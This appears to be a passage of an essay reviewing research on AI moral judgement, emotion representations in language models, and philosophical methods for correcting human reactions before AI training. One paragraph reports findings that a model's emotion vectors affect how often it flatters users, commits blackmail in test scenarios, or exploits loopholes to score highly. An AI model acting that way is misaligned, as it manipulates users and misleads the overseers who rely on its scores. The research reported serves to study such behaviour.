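In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, a close relationship shifted answers by 12 points, vivid suffering by 11 and stated benefits by 8. The models share the human tendency to favour relatives and respond to vivid suffering, but most of them responded more to stated benefits. Sauter and Schirmer kept the number of people in each dilemma the same, so their results don't show whether models neglect scope as people do. They also did not compare a named victim with a statistic.

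A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor predictor of whether it would respond to changes in them as people do. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model, agreed with the survey on only 35% of the original dilemmas, yet its shifts in response to vivid suffering correlated with people's at 0.61. Llama 3.1 70B agreed on 45%, but its shifts correlated at −0.12. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 20 dilemmas. Still, a developer who knows only that a model usually agrees with people can't tell what it will advise when a dilemma involves the user's daughter instead of a stranger.

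Whether this sensitivity is a bias depends on one's view of partiality. Sauter and Schirmer can increase or reduce it by altering a model's internal activity, but someone has to decide how much a model should have. They suggest that a legal adviser might need less of it than a personal assistant. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* similarly argues that removing biases in general requires deciding which biases, if any, a model should have.

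People also tend to regard victims as more moral than others, perhaps because this motivates them to help the victim and punish the culprit. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for this "virtuous victim" effect. In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either gives it back or breaks it. The classmate breaking the iPad is not evidence about Lucia's character, but people in an earlier study rated victims like her about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek V3.1 showed the same increase, and the other four models showed larger ones, from 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

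Some human biases were weaker in the models. People give less moral credit to a victim of sexual assault if she had at first consented to intimacy, but the models did not. This is weak evidence, because only two models rated both versions of the story, and both gave the maximum score of 9 each time. The difference between people and models was clearer in a story about an expert witness. In earlier research, mock jurors' ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence differed by about 1.5 points out of ten depending on the prestige of the witness's institution. The models' ratings differed by at most 0.6.

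Liu used one story for each effect, usually asked each model only ten times, and took the human figures from other people's experiments. The tests suggest that a model can amplify one human bias and nearly lack another, but the exact effect sizes aren't reliable. If the pattern holds, a developer can't correct a model's moral advice by assuming it makes the same errors as people.

### Emotion concepts inside a model

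Biased answers don't show what happens inside a model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt each one. Then they recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, as it processed the stories. For each emotion e they calculated:

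$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{a}_k$$

Here ā_e is the average activity for the stories about emotion e. Subtracting the average over all the emotions removes activity common to all the stories, such as activity that reflects the story format. The researchers also removed patterns that appeared in unemotional text. The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to one emotion.

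To check that the vectors respond to meaning, the researchers changed one number in a message. In the message, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the dose rises from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector becomes much more active, even though the user sounds just as cheerful.

Finding such vectors doesn't by itself show that a model has a deep grasp of emotions, because sad stories contain sad words and a method can identify sadness from those. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the procedure with a much simpler method, which represents each word by a fixed list of numbers and averages the lists over a story. This method picked the right one of 12 emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing, even though the stories never named the emotion. The test used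 new stories and didn't examine Claude. Word choice also doesn't explain the painkiller result very well, because only the dose changes there.

The main difference among the vectors correlates with how pleasant people find each emotion (0.81), and the next correlates with how intense it is (0.66). *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in two smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The study covered 26 emotions in English and Chinese, using thousands of words that people associate with them. The models' internal features also predicted how pleasant and intense people rated individual words.

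The title of that paper overstates its results, which show that models learn how people talk about emotions. A scholar could learn the same about an emotion she had never felt by reading books about it. Some of the neat grouping also comes from the method, since the researchers supplied the emotion labels to the program that mapped the words. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find the pattern surprising and expect that much simpler language models would show it too.

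### Changing the vectors

The stronger evidence comes from altering the vectors and watching what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score high if they activated the "blissful" vector and low if they activated the "hostile" vector.

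The researchers added one of these vectors to the model's activations while it processed half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% of the time with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most.

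Sofroniew and colleagues report that a model's internal representations of emotions affect how often it flatters users, commits blackmail in test scenarios, or exploits loopholes to get a high score. They call this "functional emotions", meaning that the representations cause the model to behave as a person with those emotions might. If they are right, a developer who trains a model on human writing may unintentionally give it emotional influences on its behaviour.

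The researchers say that none of this shows that the model feels anything. A writer's idea of desperation can shape what a character does next even if the writer isn't desperate. The vectors also respond to everyone's emotions, including those of users and fictional characters.

The researchers also did not find a lasting mood. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing or about to produce. While the model reads a message, they mostly reflect the user's feelings or situation, and just before it replies, they reflect the tone of the reply. To look for something more permanent, the researchers trained a classifier to detect a speaker's underlying emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. It did well on the kinds of dialogue it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional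 content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A model may still keep track of a mood by referring back to earlier parts of the conversation.

Across eight test messages, including one that called the model's last answer useless, the "loving" vector became more active just before Claude replied. This looks like a small part of what Hinton proposes, but he wants care that lasts, and the experiments found only a representation that becomes active when the model is about to give a caring reply.

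Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, questions whether "functional emotions" is the right name. In people and animals, an emotion reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation. A frightened person, for example, watches for the threat, decides faster and loses interest in food. Claude's representations of emotion change what it writes, but Goldenberg finds no such reorganisation.

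### Emotion without character

In *Functional Emotion Without Character*, Zare (2026) accepts that language models have a limited kind of functional emotion, but denies that this amounts to character, a stable set of emotional dispositions of the sort that Aristotle thought virtue required. A person can feel compassion one day and none the next, so anyone who relies on her needs to know more than whether she is capable of it. Zare argues that the same is true of AI.

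Zare thinks a system must meet three requirements to have character. It must have something like a body to regulate, so that events can be good or bad for it. It must continue over time, so that its emotional episodes add up to a history. And it must have a model of itself that connects this history to lasting values. The Anthropic experiments don't establish any of these.

The need for a body is the most debatable of the three. A body may matter to whether an emotion really belongs to the system, but a developer mainly wants to know whether the system will keep treating people well, and a system with nothing at stake for itself might do that quite reliably. Continuity is harder to do without, because care that depends on the current conversation can disappear when the conversation changes.

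Zare also points out that nobody can check an emotion representation for accuracy the way they can check a belief. A model that represents Paris as the capital of Italy is wrong. When its "terrified" vector is active, the closest check is whether terror suits the situation, which requires a standard for what deserves fear. Emotions in a machine therefore need the same outside standard as emotions in people. Even a stable character wouldn't supply it, because a system could meet all three requirements and still have indefensible aims.

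Zare concludes that giving approved answers isn't enough to show that a model is aligned. Developers would have to test whether its dispositions persist when its situation and incentives change. For example, if a chatbot encourages lonely users to call their friends, developers could start rewarding it for longer conversations and check whether it still encourages those calls.

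## Can emotional reactions be corrected before an AI learns from them?

David Hume and Adam Smith both thought that morality rests on feeling, but they wanted people to correct their feelings before judging by them. If their methods work, a developer could correct human reactions in a similar way before training an AI on them.

### Hume's and Smith's corrections

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume observes that a man may love his faithful servant more than Marcus Brutus, the Roman statesman he knows only from history books. The man doesn't conclude that the servant has the better character, because he knows he would admire Brutus more if he lived close to him. He takes up what Hume calls a general point of view, setting aside his own interests and his distance from Brutus to consider how Brutus's character affected the people around him. Hume compares this correction to the way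 people allow for distance when they judge an object's size.

Hume admits that feelings often don't follow the corrected judgement. The man still loves his servant more, so a video of his face would record the uncorrected feeling. An AI would learn about the correction only by asking him what he thinks.

Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) describes a humane European who hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He says some sad things and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake all night if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save his finger. According to Smith, this is because the man can see himself as an impartial spectator would, as only one person among many. Such a spectator knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome.

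Both methods are well suited to correcting partiality. They help less with scope neglect, because even an impartial spectator might picture a single oiled bird no matter how many were dying. They also fail if the spectator learned his reactions from a society that was wrong. Smith discusses the ancient Greek practice of abandoning unwanted infants, which was so familiar that even Plato and Aristotle accepted it.

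### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls described a more systematic method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes confidently when she is calm and informed and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may revise either one, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In the more demanding version, she also considers rival theories and the arguments for them.

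Suppose a charity volunteer has just listened to Sheri Summers, the dying girl in Batson's experiment, and feels that Sheri should go to the front of the waiting list. The volunteer's principle is that children should get help in the order they applied. She waits until she is calm, but the feeling remains. She then asks whether it would be fair for another volunteer to move a different child ahead of Sheri after listening to that child. She thinks it wouldn't, so having heard a child's voice can't be a good reason to move that child up.

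But she may also feel this way because the principle leaves out the risk that Sheri will die before her turn comes. The volunteer imagines a boy who applied last week and has a month to live, and she can't accept that he should wait a year. So she changes the principle to put the children with the least time left first. Sheri then moves from twentieth place to sixth, because five other children have less time. The volunteer may still wish that Sheri were first, but she no longer thinks Sheri should be.

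An AI that learned from the volunteer's first reaction would favour whichever child it had just heard from. If it learned only her original principle, it would let children die waiting. Her final rule is better than either, but she reached it through her reactions to two more cases, and someone who reacted differently to those would have ended up with a different rule.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

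An AI might reflect on people's behalf. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that it should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become the kind of people they hope to be. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI would make this prediction repeatedly for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

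This works well for the man who is terrified of house spiders, since he would like to be rid of the fear. The right approach is less clear when the extra knowledge would change what a person cares about. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about a simulated world. If the hunter-gatherer knew what the computer scientist knows, he might lose interest in becoming chief and start caring about the puzzle. An AI that acted on interests he doesn't have might not be helping him.

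*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody has worked out how to carry out the proposal, either. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) objects that the proposal treats people as black boxes whose wishes the AI has to guess. If the AI concluded that humanity would, on reflection, want something that sounds terrible today, people would have no good way to tell whether it had understood them better than they understand themselves or had made a mistake.

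### Better questions and better raters

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, also define the right answer as the one a person would give at reflective equilibrium, with all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time and her biases pointed out to her. But they doubt that this is well defined for real people, so they want experiments to find out which questions and raters produce good answers. For example, people may answer better when asked whether they prefer A to B in light of a particular argument than when simply asked which they prefer.

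Some raters may also be much better than others. Research on forecasting has identified amateurs who predict world events better than many professionals and stay accurate for years. Brief training also improved ordinary forecasters' predictions a year or more later. Irving and Askell hope to find or train people who are similarly good at judging arguments. They leave open whether such judges would do better with calm, factual arguments or with ones that arouse strong emotions.

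Irving and Askell are particularly interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose a manager rejects a job applicant because of a name that sounds Black. In a debate, one system could point out that nothing else in the application counts against the applicant, and the manager might reconsider. But if the manager likes having his prejudice confirmed, the system that confirms it will win. They suspect that debate makes good judges better and bad judges worse, and they don't know which group most people belong to.

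The researchers' own trials were informal. In one, two people argued about whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could show the judge only one pixel. The honest debater usually won. But in a debate about theoretical computer science, the judge sided with the liar because he had misunderstood the question and the honest debater hadn't noticed. The researchers then let the judge ask questions during the debate.

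Larger experiments have since found that debate can improve people's answers. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Irving and Askell also cite an experiment in which people who had labeled some text differently discussed it and could then change their labels, which improved the data.

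The researchers could count mistakes because these tasks had known answers, which moral questions lack. Researchers could still test whether deliberation makes people's moral judgements more stable from week to week, or less dependent on wording. The results would be useful, but consistent judgements can still be wrong, since a person can hold the same prejudice for life.

When people still disagree, Irving and Askell think an AI can usually fall back on doing nothing while people deliberate further. This is sensible before an irreversible decision, but as a general habit it would amount to omission bias. In the driver's case, doing nothing would leave the injured deer to suffer.

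### Anchoring an AI to principles

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, think collecting better reactions isn't enough. They call alignment mimetic if the AI imitates what people do, say or prefer, and anchored if its behaviour depends on something valuable for its own sake, such as honesty, fairness or health. A mimetic AI would be about as honest as the average person, while an anchored AI would always be honest, apart from recognised exceptions such as lying to a gunman about where his intended victim is.

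Their main argument is that facts about people never by themselves imply what anyone ought to do. For example, even if few people tell the truth, it doesn't follow that lying is acceptable. A developer could add the premise that machines ought to have human values, but most people cheat a little, and hardly anyone wants a machine that does the same. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and it began to imitate the racist and misogynistic messages that many of them sent.

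Kim and colleagues favour a hybrid in which the principles come from ethics and the AI learns the relevant facts from people. One of their principles is that a person's reasons for an action must still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Suppose a man steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. His action is ethical only if:

$$\Diamond_a\,P\big(R(a)\land S(a)\land \forall x\,(R(x)\Rightarrow_x S(x))\big)$$

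Here a is the thief. R(a) means that he has both reasons, wanting an item in a shop and being able to get away with stealing it, and S(a) means that he steals it. The part after ∀x means that everyone treats those reasons as justifying theft. P means that all of this can physically happen together, and ◇ₐ means that a can rationally believe it. The thief can't rationally believe it, because if everyone stole for these reasons, shops would improve their security and he could no longer get away with it.

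This test seems to rely on moral intuitions, although Kim and colleagues say it doesn't. A woman who hates traffic might drive to work at six because the roads are empty then. If everyone who hates traffic left at six, the roads would be full, so her plan fails the test just as the thief's does. Yet nobody thinks she is doing anything wrong. A defender of the test could add that her plan harms no one, but he would be looking for an exception only because he already has the intuition that she is innocent.

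Developers of language models already use written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of principles, and its choices replace many of the human ratings used in training. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a long constitution for Claude, which gives reasons for most of its guidance. It leaves much to the model's judgement but includes a few absolute prohibitions.

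Explaining the reasons partly answers a complaint by Klingefjord and colleagues, who found earlier constitutions too vague. One that drew on public suggestions included an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". A model can follow that only by relying on what it has already learned about good qualities, mostly from human writing. Even a detailed constitution uses words such as "harmful" and "fair", so human reactions still influence how the model applies it.

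Written principles can also make a model's values harder to challenge. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 frequently cited papers and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They warn that people may lose opportunities to contest the values built into AI as researchers replace human raters with synthetic data and model judges.

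### When the principle is the mistake

Sometimes a feeling is right and the principle used to correct it is wrong. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) points out that Huck has plenty of reasons for handing over Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Jim's owner has never harmed Huck, and Jim plans to steal his own children from the man who owns them. Huck has no reasons for protecting Jim, but he feels sick when Jim calls him a true friend. An AI that checked this feeling by asking Huck to justify it would have discarded it.

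Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told his generals that they had stood among hundreds of corpses and remained "decent fellows". He suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to an inner conflict. Bennett believes that Himmler had ordinary human sympathies and overrode them for the sake of principles he sincerely held.

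The eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards seems to have felt no such conflict. He thought God was right to torture sinners forever and that the saints in heaven would rejoice at the sight. Bennett considers this morality even worse than Himmler's. An AI that looked only for conflicts between Edwards's feelings and his principles would probably have found little to correct.

Bennett recommends keeping one's principles but checking them against one's sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went to the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier. After experiences such as watching a man die in a gas attack, Owen rejected the principle that it is sweet and right to die for one's country. But Bennett thinks sympathy should sometimes give way, as when a mother has to hand her sick, screaming child to the doctor, however much she wants to hold on to him. Principles also help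 people behave well when they are angry or depressed and feel little sympathy.

Readers already know that the principles in these cases were bad, but Bennett admits that people can't identify the bad parts of their own morality so easily. They can't always find them through sympathy either. Himmler said he cared whether 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging a ditch only insofar as it affected the ditch. He felt no sympathy for them that he could weigh against his principles.

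Philosophers also disagree about whether Huck deserves praise, since he thinks he is doing wrong. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) argues that he can deserve it without believing he ought to help Jim. For a developer, it matters more whether sympathy like Huck's is usually right, which we can't learn from a novel. But strong, lasting distress is at least a reason to re-examine a rule. If housing officers keep feeling sick about the evictions an AI recommends, someone should check the AI's principles before concluding that the officers are biased.

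### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They point out that the raters who train chatbots usually judge how well the chatbot does its job, by whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than report what they want for themselves.

On this view, a general-purpose AI should be a good assistant. It should admit it is unsure what a person values, leave hard personal choices to that person, and respect other people too. If a furious man asks for help humiliating his former wife, a good assistant might try to talk him out of it. It would treat his anger as information about his state of mind, without assuming that he should get what he wants while angry.

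The norms of a role can be as bad as any other principle. In Huck's Missouri, people expected a good neighbour to return a runaway slave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that everyone affected should have a say in the norms, including Jim, who would certainly have objected to this one.

They also suggest giving more weight to the people a decision affects most. Suppose eight out of ten raters think a joke is harmless, but the two it targets find it degrading. A majority vote would approve the joke. A developer could instead recruit more raters from the targeted group, or even go by the strongest objection. This would counteract some of the partiality in human reactions, but it wouldn't help animals or people who aren't born yet, because they can't rate anything. Someone would have to represent them, and would need a standard for doing it well.

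### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues developed a way to collect people's considered values and tried it with 500 Americans. Each participant picked a difficult request to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what mattered in answering it, and summarised their answers on a "values card". A participant might begin with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" and end with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. About 97% of participants produced a card.

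Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. If most thought so, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting moral graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, which passes a value's support on to any value that people consider wiser.

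Suppose people think value A is wiser than value B, and value D is wiser than A. If each value starts with 1 point and passes 85% of its total to the value judged wiser, B has 1 point, A has 1.85 and D has about 2.57. D comes first even if many more people voted for A over B than for D over A. In the trial, one value was particularly common among women who had considered or had an abortion. It rose in the PageRank ordering as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The method may therefore give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance.

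About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, and 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. These figures measure whether people endorse the process, not whether their values improved. GPT-4 also wrote each story to make the change seem like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may be due to how the stories were written. Reversing the stories for half of the participants would help show how much. Klingefjord and colleagues hadn't yet trained and tested a model on the graph, so the trial can't show whether such a model would give better advice.

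The interviews may also avoid some disagreements without resolving them. A person who says that abortion is murder may mean it literally, and then a card about finding experienced advisers leaves out her main claim. Participants who began with slogans were, however, just as likely as others to say that their cards expressed what they cared about. But two people can agree on how to talk to a frightened girl and still disagree about whether she may have an abortion.

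### Do corrections just rely on other intuitions?

Each of these corrections needs a standard, and the standard seems to rest on intuitions too. Hume assumes that distance makes no moral difference. The charity volunteer relies on her sense of fairness, and the moral graph relies on what people find wise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to use formal theories of moral reasoning, but they concede that people would ultimately have to test those theories against human judgements. In value-learning terms, each correction includes a normative assumption.

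Checking one intuition against another can help catch errors unless both have the same source. If they do, the check is like confirming a newspaper story by buying a second copy of the same paper. Suppose a person's immediate feeling about yes-or-no moral questions is wrong 30% of the time, and her judgement about fairness is wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, both are right 56% of the time and both are wrong 6% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is only about 10% (6 out of 62).

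Agreement between an emotional reaction and another judgement is much weaker evidence if their errors have a common cause. Edwards's feelings about sinners and his theory of divine justice probably supported each other, so their agreement was poor evidence for either. A developer should therefore compare reactions with judgements that are likely to go wrong in different ways, such as those of people from other cultures or of the people who would be made worse off. Such comparisons can correct many errors, but not those that nearly everybody shares.

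### Does the order of reflection decide the result?

Suppose a man is inclined to accept three claims about the trolley cases: it is right to flip the switch, it is wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge, and there is no moral difference between the two acts. Any two of these claims are consistent, but all three can't be true. If he considers them one at a time and rejects any claim that conflicts with those he has already accepted, he will always reject the last one. The order alone would determine whether he becomes a utilitarian, an opponent of flipping the switch, or a believer in the moral difference.

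Rawls's method is less rigid, because the man can go back and give up whichever claim he finds least convincing. But the order may also affect how convincing he finds each claim. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, order influenced even the general principles that philosophers endorsed.

An AI that simulated a person's reflection could try taking the person's judgements in different orders. Ten judgements can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but a random sample of a thousand orders would give a good estimate of how often each conclusion results. The AI could treat a conclusion as stable if nearly all the sampled orders led to it, and leave the decision to the person if the results were split. With real people, researchers could give different groups the same cases in different orders and discard conclusions that depended heavily on the order.

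This would remove conclusions that people reach only because of where they started, but not necessarily Edwards's approval of eternal torture, which he might have reached wherever he started.
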